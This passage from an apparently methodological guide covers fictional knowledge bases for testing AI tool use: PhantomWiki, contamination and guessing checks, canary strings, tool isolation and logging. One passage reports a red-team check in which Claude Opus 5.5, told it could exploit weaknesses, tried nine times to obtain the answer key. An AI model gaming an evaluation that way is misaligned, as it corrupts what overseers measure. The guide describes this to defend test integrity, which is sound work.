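Many benchmark makers work in the opposite order, generating or collecting text first and then extracting questions and answers from it. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) illustrates the risk with LoCoMo, a widely used test of memory for long conversations. An outside audit found damaging errors in the reference answers to 99 of its 1,540 questions (6.4%), which means a model can lose points on those questions for a correct answer.

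Spencer's own benchmark, from July 2026, tests how well AI assistants remember what they have learned about a user. The 20 users are fictional, and so are the facts about them. For each user, the procedure runs as follows:

1. A program writes a script of the user's life. The script is a timeline of facts, each with the period during which it is true and the channel through which the assistant learns it: a chat, an email the user sent or an email the user received.
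2. A language model, Amazon Nova Pro, writes a chat or an email for each event from a list of the facts it must contain.
3. A checking step looks for each of those facts in the text. If one is missing, the model writes the text again.
4. A program fills in the questions and answers from the script, never from the chats and emails.

Suppose a model writes a profile of Runa and mistakenly gives her badge number as 91725. A tester who takes the answers from the profile will copy the error without noticing, but one who starts from the triples still has the correct answer, 91752, and can find the mistake by comparing it with the profile. Without that comparison, the tester would mark the model being tested wrong for correctly reading the profile.

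Spencer's checking step catches missing facts but not added ones, such as Runa's sex in the example. A later test, in which a model received all the text and tried to answer every question, exposed one case where Nova Pro had invented content. The model correctly answered 215 of the 220 questions, and Spencer removed the other five. The expected answers to those five matched the script, but the only evidence for them was a message from a third party, such as a relative's email, and the model declined to state them as facts. A script can therefore guarantee that an answer is true in the fictional world, but not that the text gives a reader enough reason to believe it.

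The dates in the script also affect the triples and the questions. If Runa changed managers in March, her "reports to" triple would need a start date and an end date, and a question about her manager would have to include the month.

### PhantomWiki

Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomWiki*, automated the whole procedure without using a language model at any point. They chose to invent a world because changes to real facts spread. If a tester moves Mozart's birth to 2025, for example, Beethoven's article can no longer say that the two might have met in 1787. Their program builds a world of *n* people in six steps:

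1. **Family trees.** The program repeatedly picks a person and adds a parent or a child until there are *n* people. The user can set the number of trees, their depth and the maximum number of children.
2. **Friendships.** Any two people become friends with the same probability *p*, which makes the friendships an Erdős–Rényi random graph. On average, each person has *p*(*n* − 1) friends. To give people three friends each in a world of 5,000, *p* has to be about 0.0006.
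3. **Personal facts.** Surnames follow the family trees, and dates of birth fit the family relations. The program draws each person's job and hobby at random from lists of more than 300 jobs and 600 hobbies.
4. **Articles.** Templates turn the facts into sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." The articles average about 160 tokens and mention only immediate family, so they include siblings and sons but not nephews.
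5. **Questions.** A grammar (a set of rules for building sentences) places one phrase inside another. "Who is the friend of David?" can grow into "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?"
6. **Answers.** The program writes each question a second time as a query in Prolog, a logic programming language. Prolog then finds every answer that follows from the facts.

To find nephews, Prolog needs a rule as well as the facts:

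nephew(*X*, *Y*) :- sibling(*X*, *A*), son(*A*, *Y*)

*Y* is a nephew of *X* if *X* has a sibling *A* and *A* has a son *Y*. The question "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is ..." therefore takes four steps: find the birdwatcher, the friend, the friend's sibling and the sibling's son. Finding a second cousin takes five steps on its own. Because the number of steps comes from the rules, it measures difficulty independently of any model's performance.

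The articles are deliberately plain. Gong and colleagues tried having Llama-3.3-70B write them, but found factual errors and went back to templates. Later work suggests that this problem is manageable. Gu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write articles about renamed real entities, giving it only the invented names so that it could not add what it remembered. After automatic filters removed faulty pages, two researchers checked 798 facts against 28 pages. They found no contradictions, and the pages contained 98.8% of the facts. Before writing questions, Gu and colleagues also had a model check which facts the text included, a step that templates make unnecessary.

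Text that people write by hand can also fail to match the facts. In one of the worked examples in Gong and colleagues' prompts, the question is about "William Smock" but the article is about "Williams Smock".

### How scores change with the size of the world

Gong and colleagues tested four models, all since superseded, on 500 questions per world. They gave the models access to the articles in three ways. In the first, the prompt contained every article. In the second, the prompt contained only the four articles that a search found most similar to the question. In the third, the model worked as an agent, alternating between reasoning and tool calls for up to 50 steps. It could fetch an article by its title or search for a phrase.

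The table gives F1 scores for worlds of 50, 500 and 5,000 people, in that order. Since many questions have several answers, F1 measures the overlap between the model's list of answers and the complete list. All three methods used prompts with examples of step-by-step reasoning. The articles for 5,000 people were too long to fit in any of the prompts.

| Model | Every article in the prompt | One search for four articles | Agent with tools |
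|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 / 41.0 / – | 14.1 / 7.3 / 7.0 | 38.7 / 37.4 / 36.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.4 / 26.0 / – | 20.0 / 11.5 / 8.7 | 35.8 / 35.6 / 30.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.6 / 25.2 / – | 13.4 / 7.9 / 5.3 | 30.9 / 27.0 / 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 52.4 / 19.7 / – | 16.1 / 9.6 / 8.0 | 5.5 / 3.6 / 4.7 |

With 50 people, every model did best when it had all the articles in its context. With 500, Llama and Gemini did better as agents. The agents' scores fell fairly little as the world grew, because an agent reads only the articles it retrieves.

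In the worlds of 50 people, scores also fell as the number of reasoning steps rose. Models scored almost perfectly on the easiest questions, both as agents and with every article in the prompt. Scores approached zero at around 15 steps with every article in the prompt, and were already near zero at five steps with a single search. The question "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?" does not name the friend, so a search based on it cannot find the friend's article. An agent can read David's article first and then look up the friend.

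Testing the same world in several ways helps explain why a model fails. DeepSeek had the highest score of all when it could read every article, so its 5.5 as an agent doesn't mean it couldn't reason about family trees. Gong and colleagues attribute the low score to poor tool calling.

The size of a world can also change which system looks best, so testing only a small one can lead to the wrong choice for long use. Spencer compared two kinds of memory for an assistant, a summary of limited length that drops older material and a graph that keeps every fact with its source. After three weeks of a user's history, the summary led by 81.2% to 75.9%. After nine weeks, the graph led by 90.4% to 78.4%.

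### A new world for each evaluation

Gong and colleagues publish the program rather than a fixed set of questions, so each evaluation can use a new world. On eight processor cores, generating a world of 100 people takes about a second, one of 100,000 takes under six minutes, and one of a million takes nearly four hours. The number of possible worlds is enormous. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, and each pair may or may not be friends, which allows 2^1225 friendship networks, a number with 369 digits. Varying people's jobs and hobbies allows even more worlds.

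Scores from different worlds are only comparable if the worlds are equally hard. Roig tested this by generating four sets of documents with the same settings but different random seeds. The accuracy of the best models varied by less than 2% between sets, and the four models tested ranked in the same order each time. This is good evidence that Roig's sets of business documents are equally hard, but scores would vary more in a small world like the one with Tarnholt, where a single ambiguous question has a larger effect on the score.

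A model can't have memorized the answers for a newly generated world, but the rest of PhantomWiki is public. A developer could generate thousands of worlds and train a model on them, which would teach it the article format, the types of question and a routine for finding second cousins. Its score would then overstate how well it handles unfamiliar databases. Gong and colleagues did not test how well their method resists contamination and left that to future work.

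### Rules, renaming or a model's imagination

A tester can generate a fictional world from rules, as PhantomWiki does, or ask a language model to make one up. A tester can also rename the entities in a real knowledge graph, which is a network of facts stored as subject-relation-object triples.

Generating the world from rules gives the tester the most control. The tester knows every fact, can make the world any size and can set how many steps each question takes. The world is less realistic, though, because it contains only what the rules put there. In PhantomWiki, jobs have no connection with age or family, and two people with a friend in common are no more likely to be friends than any other pair. One character, Dino Beltran, is an associate professor born in the year 958. Gu and colleagues consider sentences like those in PhantomWiki too simple to test reasoning in realistic settings.

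Renaming the entities in real data keeps its irregular structure. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) used this method to create facts that were absent from a model's training data. GPT-4o-mini first invented names for the countries in a graph based on Wikidata, then named each of the other entities based on neighbours that already had fictional names. The finished graph had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 links of 39 types, far more variety than most people would think to write rules for. Gu and colleagues also renamed part of Wikidata, keeping related names consistent so that a city and its university still match. Tighidet and colleagues used templates to produce fictional versions of real documents.

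The tester gives up some control in return, because the source determines which relations exist and how they connect. Any mistakes in the source also carry over. The facts can also reveal the original. As Gu and colleagues point out, a mountain 8,848 metres high is recognisable as Everest under any name. If Tarnholt were a renamed real company, its headcount, founding year and home port might together identify it.

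A language model can supply details that rules leave out. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, asked models to invent elections, sports tournaments and natural disasters for the years 2030 to 2035, using real events from Wikidata as patterns. The invented events are vivid and interconnected, such as a fictional Typhoon Kael that causes floods in Okinawa. The researchers wanted to test ways of adding new facts to a model's weights, but a tool could return the same material.

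To keep their fictional world consistent, Zheng and colleagues checked by hand that each typhoon's severity matched its wind speed and that no two disasters struck the same place at the same time. They had to edit about 35% of the 24,530 entities. Like the football questions of Chen and colleagues, the benchmark will go out of date, starting in 2030.

Another weakness of model-written facts is that when one model generates a plausible value, another may be able to guess it. Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024), in *KBLAM*, used GPT to generate about 135,000 triples to train a method for attaching a knowledge base to a language model. They instructed GPT to make the values unrelated to the names, so that the answers would have to come from the knowledge base. This makes the facts harder to guess but also less natural. Their method did worse on facts taken from emails at the energy company Enron,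 and they suggest that this was because the real values looked entirely different from GPT's.

For most tests of tool use, the best choice seems to be a combination like Spencer's, in which a program sets the facts and a model only does the writing. The tester keeps control of the answers and gets more natural text, but has to check it. Small worlds don't need a program. *MEME* (2026), a test of memory in AI assistants, uses two worlds of 39 and 51 entities that its makers built by hand, with invented products such as "Crysthene DB".

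How much realism matters depends on what the tester wants to conclude. Roig argues that an artificial corpus sets a minimum standard, and rightly notes that meeting it doesn't guarantee success on real documents. But Roig's claim that a system that can't extract facts from artificial documents will also fail on real ones is too strong. Tighidet and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 15.7% when documents were fictional, so a model that narrowly fails on invented material might still pass on familiar subjects.

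### Bare records

The simplest fictional knowledge base is a set of unconnected records, with no invented world linking them. Sethi and colleagues used records from 16 imaginary systems, including banking, stock control and medical results. They asked for values such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, the stock of item SKU-7GX42 or the latest haemoglobin value of patient PT-55217. Each system has one tool, and the questions don't reveal the values. Because the experiment is about failed lookups, the tools never return a usable value. A tester who wants to measure successful lookups would have to add a usable value to each record.

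Bare records are quick to produce and hard to get wrong. They have no relations that could contradict each other and no prose that could add or omit a fact, and a code such as ACCT-88213-K is less likely than a person's name to belong to someone real. But a tester can't use them to check whether a model can follow a link from one record to another. If the Tarnholt world were reduced to bare records, it would contain only five badge numbers and two headcounts. The tester could still ask for Runa's badge number but not for her manager's, because the link between Runa and her manager would be missing.

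## Checking that the answers cannot be recalled or guessed

A correct answer about Tarnholt Freight is evidence of tool use only if the model had no other way to get it. An answer can leak in four ways:

- The name belongs to something real, and the training data contain the fact in question.
- The value is easy to guess.
- The name, the question or the list of answer options hints at the value.
- The tester publishes the test, and a later model trains on it.

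A tester has to check separately whether a model can guess the answers and whether it can recall them. A model might guess a person's nationality from their name, even if the name appears nowhere on the web. It might also recall a five-digit badge number that nobody could guess, if that number was in its training data.

### Names that already exist

The easiest check is to compare each name with a public database. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, used a name generator to invent people, towns, bands and companies, then discarded any name that matched the label of a Wikidata entry. A program can check thousands of names this way, but it finds only exact matches with existing entries.

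*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports that a web search for each of its made-up entities found no match. The experimenters also asked Llama-3.3-70B, in varied wordings, whether each of 156 candidates was real, and dropped the five it got wrong on average, four of which were made up. The model may have based its answers for those four on how the names looked, so its mistakes don't prove that the entities exist, but they do show that a model can treat an invented name as familiar.

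The most direct check counts how often a name occurs in a training corpus, the collection of text that a model learns from. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) assembled more than 60,000 invented terms and entities from pieces of real ones. They kept only those with no exact match in Dolma v1.7, a public corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. Their search tool, Infini-gram, is case-sensitive, so they added up the counts for four capitalisations of each name.

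*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tests whether models fall back on vaguer, safer answers about unfamiliar entities. Corpus counts are unusually informative here because the models tested, the Pythia family, trained only on a public corpus called The Pile, so the counts show how often a name appeared in their training data. For each type of fact, the study sampled 500 real names and 500 synthetic names written by another model. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times in the training portion of The Pile, and the median synthetic name between 0 and 2 times.

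That is a large difference, but a median of 2 still means that at least half of the synthetic names in that group appeared in real text twice or more. Invented names of people matched real text most often. Srinivas and colleagues checked only a sample because they had several synthetic names for every real one, and they acknowledge that the matches may have skewed their results. A tester with a few hundred entities can count the occurrences of every name.

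| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata labels | Entities with an entry under exactly that name | Entities without an entry, and other spellings |
| Web search | Obscure and recent namesakes, often including near matches | Pages that have gone offline, and text that search engines don't index |
| Corpus count | Every exact occurrence in one known corpus | Other spellings, and training data outside that corpus |

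When the invented entities belong to one field, a specialist register can help check that their names aren't already in use. Helmholtz HZI's *Fake Bugs Animation*, a web page from a German infection research centre, describes bacterial names that were made from Latin roots and do not appear in the recognised databases of species and strains. For Tarnholt Freight, the equivalent would be to search a register of companies.

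Exact matching misses variants of a name, so a search for "Runa Stelvick" won't find "R. Stelvick" or "Stelvick, Runa". Exact matching also misses real things described in other words. For example, PhantomBench's invented terms include "levamisole dermatitis", which had no match in Dolma. But levamisole is a real drug, and doctors have described the skin damage it can cause, so a model may well know something about the condition.

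Some matches are harmless, such as the film villain called Zorg, so the tester should read the matches before discarding a name. It also helps to search for the surname alone and for the name together with the value.

Asking the model whether it recognises a name is a poor substitute for these searches. Jung and Gonen tested six models on the full benchmark. When asked what non-existent things meant, the models gave information about them in 33.4% of cases. When asked directly whether the things existed, the models neither denied it nor declined to answer in 16.2% of cases. A fluent description of Tarnholt Freight would therefore not be evidence that the company appears in the training data.

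### Values that a model can guess

If the people in a fictional world have 20 equally common occupations, a random guess is right 5% of the time. But suppose that 40% of them are farmers. A model that answers "farmer" to every question then scores 40%, without knowing anything about anyone. In general, if *p*(*v*) is the share of questions whose answer is *v*, the best constant guess scores

*g* = the largest *p*(*v*)

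The number of possible answers can therefore be a misleading guide to how often guesses will be correct. Even a model that guessed each occupation as often as it occurs would score above 5%. If the other 19 occupations share the remaining 60% equally, the model would score 0.4² + 19 × (0.6/19)², or about 18%.

A model that hasn't seen the tester's list of occupations can still guess the common ones, because a realistic fictional world tends to copy real-world proportions. *SearchGym* (2026) reports that two search agents, working in a world of fictional encyclopedia pages, gave up early when they met unfamiliar terms and guessed generic answers such as "English". Those guesses would have scored well if most people in that world had spoken English.

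Guessing changes what a score with the tool means. Say a model gets 64% of the occupation questions right. Let *u* be the share of questions for which it obtained the occupation through the tool, and assume that it answered all of those correctly and guessed the rest. Then

*u* + (1 − *u*)*g* = 0.64

The tool supplied the answer for 62% of the questions (*u*) if *g* is 5%, but for 40% if *g* is 40%.

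The simplest remedy is to draw values evenly from a long list, or to ask for numbers. Saynova and colleagues left out types of fact for which a few answers dominated. Lenient scoring can make answers easier to guess again. If the tester accepts any headcount within 10% of 4,173, there are 835 acceptable answers, and the chance of guessing one rises from about 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 11.

### How many closed-book questions are enough

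These calculations assume that the tester knows how the model guesses. The closed-book condition measures this directly, as long as the tester requires a best guess, as in MemToC. A refusal would hide what the model could have guessed.

Suppose that the model gets none of *n* questions right. Its true guessing rate *g* might still be above zero, but a high rate would make such a result unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of *g* at which a run of *n* wrong answers has a probability of just 5%:

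(1 − *g*)^*n* = 0.05

so *g* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*. For 300 questions, the limit is about 1%. Three correct answers out of 300 would raise it to about 2.6%. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 questions without a single correct answer.

The formula requires independent trials. Thirty questions asked ten times each are not 300 independent trials, because a model mostly repeats its answers. Three hundred questions about one company are not independent either, since a single real namesake could reveal many of the answers. The guessing rate is also more useful when calculated separately for each type of question. If a test has 150 badge numbers with a guessing rate of 0% and 150 occupations with a rate of 40%, the average of 20% is wrong for both types.

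Some testers use the closed-book condition as a filter. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025), a benchmark for search agents, drops any question that the agents answered correctly within three attempts without searching. This removes most questions whose answers a model remembers, since the model will usually produce a remembered fact at least once in three attempts, but it is less effective against guesses. A question that a model guesses correctly 20% of the time has a 51% chance (0.8³) of staying in the benchmark, and the model will still guess it 20% of the time afterward. The remaining questions score zero closed-book only because the filter removed the others, so the tester has to ask them again without search to measure the guessing rate.

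### Hints in the name and the question

A model has general associations with an entity's name even if the entity never appeared in its training data. Saynova and colleagues used these associations to collect examples of models answering from a rule of thumb instead of a remembered fact. They invented names so that there would be no facts to remember, inserted them into sentence openings such as "[name] was born in", and recorded how GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models continued them. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the same statement.

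The models were confident about a great many people who don't exist. For GPT-2 XL alone, Saynova and colleagues collected 8,352 confident completions that they could trace to one of three cues. They also devised a test for each cue:

- **The origin of the name.** GPT-2 XL made Hirashima Hideyoshi a citizen of Japan. To detect this, the experimenters asked the model in which country or city the name is common.
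- **The wording of the question.** The model gave Balo Windhair Canadian citizenship. Here they replaced the name with "He" or "She" and looked for the same answer.
- **Overlap between name and answer.** The model wrote that Olre Hellspirit was originally from Hell. A comparison of the two strings is enough to catch this.

A tester can apply the same tests to the reference answers in a knowledge base. If "Japan" is the stored nationality and also one of the model's first ten answers to the question about where the name is common, the tester should change the name or the nationality. The three tests miss some hints. They found no cue for another 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident answers. Some of these answers seem to come from famous namesakes. The model connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist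 Napoleon Chagnon. All three models are old, and a newer model that has learned more names could have more such associations.

Assigning values at random, without regard to the name, is a stronger protection. No rule for guessing answers from names can then do better, on average, than always giving the best single guess. The badge numbers in the Tarnholt world meet this condition, but a question about what Brindlow Glass makes would not, because the name suggests the answer. Random assignment also makes the world somewhat less realistic. If nationalities were random, for example, most people called Hideyoshi would come from somewhere other than Japan.

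The text around a name can also give the answer away. Srinivas and colleagues used sentences such as "Australian cyclist Allan Peiper, having competed in five Tour de France, was born in", where the answer is the Australian state of Victoria. They had a language model remove words like "Australian", but also told it to replace Peiper with other Australian-sounding names. This suited their study, which was designed so that real and synthetic names would differ only in familiarity. In a test of tool use, an Australian-sounding name would still hint at the answer.

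The tester can see how much a name contributes by changing only the name in a question. Helmholtz HZI's *Gauge Knowledge* describes this procedure for invented microbes, whose names range from "Silver Pine" to the Latin-looking "Luminaricella splendens". If the closed-book answers change systematically with the name, the model is getting information from the name.

Multiple-choice questions introduce hints of their own, which open questions avoid. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon". The options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright", and only the last is a person. Across all the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 31% before it had seen any of the fictional material, compared with 25% for random guessing.

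### What replacing the names did in MemGym

*MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) shows in practice how much a model can answer unaided. The benchmark tests the notes that AI agents keep during long tasks. In one part, an agent works through a large collection of research documents from real academic sources and has to combine facts it met several steps apart. The control is an agent without notes, which should do badly.

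In a pilot on 5 April, agents without notes scored between 0.70 and 0.85 out of 1. Xu and colleagues concluded that the model was answering from its training. They then had a language model list the methods, organisations, people, numbers and years in each item and invent substitutes for them. A program applied the substitutions to the questions, answers and documents. In a run on 12 April, the average score was 0.113 without notes and 0.808 with them.

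The substitutions probably account for much of this fall, but between the two runs Xu and colleagues also repaired the step that verifies each item and the procedure for retrying failed ones. Either repair could have removed easy items. To isolate the effect of the substitutions, they would have had to run the same items with real and invented names and keep everything else the same, as Gu and colleagues did in SynthWorlds.

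Replacing the names did not completely solve the problem either. On a later set of 1,194 items, agents without notes scored 0.330 on questions with three steps, 0.290 on those with four and 0.009 on those with five or six. The average across all items was about 0.27, which is not the share of questions answered correctly, because a judge awarded partial credit. The average is still far from zero, partly because the rule for accepting items admits any with a score of up to 0.5 without notes. The control may also not be strictly closed-book, since Xu and colleagues describe it in one place as a check on what the model remembers from training and in another as a check that no single document contains the answer.

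### The difficulty of inventing distinct material

Another problem is that when a language model writes a large amount of fiction, the results resemble one another. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried to prevent this in FictionalQA, a dataset for studying how models memorise facts. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events, giving it a year and some random words for each and telling it to avoid science fiction. The model expanded each event into an outline and then into 15 documents, including news articles, blog posts and company manuals. It wrote five questions per document, 7,500 in all.

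The same model then tried to answer every question twice, once without the document and once with it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues removed exact duplicates and the questions the model could answer without the document. This left 3,036 questions, about 40% of the total. At that rate, a tester who needs 1,000 usable questions would need to generate about 2,500.

The remaining questions still overlap. For example, Lake Ypsilon is both where the first pilot test of the "Ring of Silence Protocol" took place and where a sound-absorbing moat was first used, so it answers two questions. A model that guesses one correctly may also guess the other, so the two are not the independent trials that the 300-question calculation requires.

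The names also repeat. The answer to one question is Lila Sorvino, an ice cream entrepreneur, and the wrong options, taken from the answers to other questions, include Dr. Lila Harrington and Lillian Abbott. In *ReSeek* (2025), which uses fictional documents generated by GPT-5, Taylor Swift becomes "Lila Starling". These few examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that language models reuse a small set of names, which other models might guess. A program that generates names by combining syllables at random avoids this problem.

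The blind check shows only that GPT-4o could not answer the questions in 2024. A stronger model might be able to, so the tester should repeat the check with every model under test.

### When a later model trains on the test

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' main experiments tested what happens when fictional material gets into training data. They continued training several Llama and Gemma models on a mix of 95% ordinary web text and 5% fictional documents. The training data did not include the questions. After training on documents covering two-thirds of the events, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 31.9% to 45.3% on multiple-choice questions about those events.

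It also improved from 30.5% to 43.4% on questions about the other third, whose documents it had never seen. The two gains are nearly equal, so most of the improvement cannot have come from learning particular facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues attribute it to general patterns in the fictional text, and they suspect that the events overlap more than intended. The answer options also contributed. "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, and the model had originally chosen it in 54 of the 183 unseen-event questions that it newly got right.

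For a test of tool use, this means publishing one set of questions can raise scores on a new set from the same generator. The danger is smaller when the answers are random numbers, because knowing the generator's style doesn't help a model guess Runa's badge number. The experiment also used far more fictional text than a leaked benchmark would add to normal training. Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open what happens when fictional text makes up 0.0005% of the training data instead of 5%.

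The models quickly memorised the leaked structured outlines of the events, but this helped them least with the questions. They learned more usable knowledge from the varied documents, though this may be partly because there were far more documents than outlines. Still, a tester who publishes the same facts in news stories, blog posts and encyclopedia entries probably makes them easier to learn.

### Fresh worlds, private tests and marker strings

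Testers can protect a test from later training by generating new material for each evaluation, keeping the questions private, or putting a marker in the published files.

Generating new test material for each evaluation gives the best protection against remembered answers. PhantomWiki generates its worlds this way, and Jung and Gonen provide a program for making new names because a fixed list might end up in training data. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) generate the questions in *HalluLens* during the evaluation. They point out that this makes results harder to reproduce, so scores have to vary little between versions of the test. The tester can save the random seed and publish each world after using it so that others can check old results.

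Even when the facts are new, a model may have been trained on questions in the same format. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes training search agents in PhantomWiki worlds, on questions that link up to seven relations. This training is meant to teach agents to search well, but it also gives them practice with the format, which can inflate their PhantomWiki scores.

A private test keeps both its facts and its format out of public training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mention benchmarks that accept submissions to a closed server and never release their questions. But outsiders can't check those questions, just as they can't check a company's private records. And if the model runs on its developer's computers, every evaluation sends the questions there, so the tester has to rely on the developer's promise not to train on them.

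A marker string (often called a canary) is a long random code that the tester includes in every published file. Developers who want to keep the test out of their training data can search for the code and delete the files that contain it. The tester can later give a model the first half of the code. If the model produces the rest, it has almost certainly trained on a file with the marker.

A model's failure to complete the code is much weaker evidence than success. Someone may have copied the questions to another site without the marker, or the model may have learned the facts but not the code. The second possibility is realistic because Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that models learn plausible text more readily than random strings. A marker can't prevent a leak, but it can reveal one and helps careful developers keep the questions out of training data.

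None of these measures helps if the model can find the published test during the evaluation. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of this problem in agents with live web access. The search results may reveal that a question belongs to a benchmark, a page may contain the passage the question is based on, or a page may state the answer. For a fictional knowledge base, the tester can avoid all three by cutting off access to the open web. If the agent needs web search for other parts of its work, the tester has to block the sites that host the test and check the logs for copies found on other sites.

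Once a test is public, the tester should repeat the closed-book questions with each new model. If a model answers "4,173" for Tarnholt's headcount without the tool, the answer has leaked. The tester then has to invent a new company, because a new headcount stored under the old name would be an altered fact.

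## Putting the knowledge base behind a tool and scoring what the model does

Once a model can neither recall nor guess the facts, the tester must make sure the tool is the only way to get them. The tester then asks each question under several conditions and scores the results from a log. In the examples below, the tool is a program named `lookup`, which takes an entity's name and returns its record.

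### Closing the other routes to a fact

Many agents can open files and run commands, so an agent asked for the headcount of Tarnholt Freight might find 4,173 without calling `lookup`. The number could be in any of these places:

- the database file, if the agent can open it directly
- the file that holds the questions and reference answers
- logs, caches or notes from an earlier run
- the instructions, the tool's description or a worked example

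The tester can prevent most of this by running the tool as a separate service whose files the agent cannot read, and by starting each question in a new conversation with an empty workspace. It also helps to check whether the stored values appear in anything the model receives before its first tool call. For the Tarnholt world, that means searching for five badge numbers and two headcounts, with and without commas.

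In *TwinLab-Bench*, Wan and Zhu (2026) had to hide much more complicated answers from the tested agent. Each of their 52 tasks comes from the records of a real laboratory. The agent receives the notes and data that the laboratory had at one point in its work, requests experiments from a simulated laboratory, and writes a report. A separate judge compares the report with what the real laboratory later found. Wan and Zhu listed which materials each participant can see, blocked the source records from web search, and had a program scan everything that reached the agent through its tools. A run is invalid if the scan finds a blocked phrase.

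They also tested their design for loopholes by telling Claude Opus 5.5, on four tasks, that the laboratory was simulated and that it could exploit any weakness. The model made nine attempts, all of which failed. In seven of them, it asked the laboratory staff for things like the answer key or an underlying table. A tester can run the same check on a fictional knowledge base by telling the agent to find the headcount any way it can and then reading the log.

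The tool should be an ordinary program, not a language model simulating a database. When Wan and Zhu had a model answer experimental requests from a task description alone, its replies deviated from the real record 41% of the time. Giving it the raw records reduced this to 14%, and giving it file tools and purpose-built calculators reduced it to 2%. A simple database lookup avoids the problem. IBM describes an evaluation that uses locally hosted, database-backed tools so that the same call always returns the same result.

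### What to log

A wrong answer may come from a bad tool request, output the model never read, or a mistake in using what it read. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases with 158 multiple-choice questions about PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. The agent writes an input file, runs the simulation and looks up a value such as the pH.

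In one condition, the simulator's report went straight into the model's context. In another, the agent received a table of contents and had to open the report itself, which lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.7% to 58.0%. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues stored every message, call and return, and re-ran 11,007 simulator calls. For each question with a numeric answer, they then measured three rates:

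- **Build (*p*):** how often one of the agent's simulations produced the correct value.
- **Exposure (*s*):** how often the value reached the agent, if a simulation had produced it.
- **Closure (*c*):** how often the agent answered correctly, if the value had reached it.

Accuracy is then *psc* + *u*, where *u* is the share of questions that the agent got right without having seen the value. For GPT-5.2, the rates in percent were:

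| How the agent received the report | Build | Exposure | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its context | 65.0 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| As a file to open | 62.5 | 90.7 | 82.4 |

The agent produced the right value nearly as often in both conditions, but used it less often when it had to open a file. In 60.3% of those runs, it never opened the report. Instead, it usually read a second file that it had asked the simulator to write, which gave the same values to more decimal places. On one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read the second file, truncated the number to 2.750 and chose the wrong option. Telling the models to round correctly did not help, but telling them to answer from the report raised GPT-5.2's closure to 98.8%.

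For a fictional knowledge base, the equivalent questions are whether the model requested the right record, whether the value reached it, and whether the answer used that value. To answer them, the tester needs to log:

- everything the model received, including the instructions and tool descriptions
- every call with its arguments, and every return exactly as the model received it
- every file the agent opened
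- the final answer, the model version, the settings and the version of the database

A tool result that contains the correct value does not show that the model used it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, the retrieved material contained the correct value in 55 of the hardest episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

### Who makes the call

The tester can let the model decide whether to call the tool, force it to call the tool, or give it the tool's output without a call. LangChain, a software library for building applications with language models, documents the usual settings. "Auto" lets the model decide, "required" makes it call at least one tool, and "none" prevents it from calling any. The tester can also name a specific tool the model must call.

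| Arrangement | What the test measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides | Deciding to look, requesting the right record and using the return | Nothing, but the log has to separate the stages |
| The tester forces a call | Requesting the right record and using the return | Whether the model would have looked |
| The tester supplies the return | Using the return | Whether the model would have looked, and what it would have requested |

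A test of whether a model uses its tools should include the arrangement where the model decides whether to call them, since this is closest to normal use. The other two arrangements help explain a low score. If a model does badly when left to decide but well when forced to call the tool, its main problem is failing to look things up.

Forcing a call can also change how the model responds. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a Claude model forced to call a tool gives no explanation beforehand, even if the user asks for one, and Claude Mythos Preview does not accept forced calls. Anthropic notes elsewhere that a forced call skips the reasoning step on models that adjust how much they reason. The missing reasoning may therefore explain part of any difference between forced and voluntary calls. Instructing the model to look up the record before answering is a gentler alternative, though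 the model may not follow the instruction.

Supplying the tool's return, as MemToC does, gives the tester exact control over what the model sees, but models may treat supplied text differently from the result of their own call, as Yang and colleagues found for code output. A compromise is to let the model make its own call and then replay the run from that point. Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on 131 questions and continued each run in two ways, once with the report in the context and once with the table of contents. Over three repeats, accuracy averaged 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents. Both continuations used the same simulation, so the gap came from how the agent received the report.

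### The core conditions

A basic test asks every question under three conditions:

- **No tool.** The model has to give its best guess.
- **Working tool.** The model can call `lookup`, which returns the stored value, 4,173.
- **Swapped value.** The question, instructions and tool are the same, but the database now gives the headcount as 6,820.

High accuracy with the working tool supports only the argument by elimination. The value swap tests grounding in the causal sense directly, because the tester changes one value behind the tool and checks whether the answer changes with it.

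Suppose someone carelessly used Tarnholt's actual record as an example in the description of `lookup`. A model could then answer 4,173 without calling the tool. The no-tool condition would not reveal this, because removing the tool also removes its description. In the swapped condition, the model would still answer 4,173, making the leak obvious.

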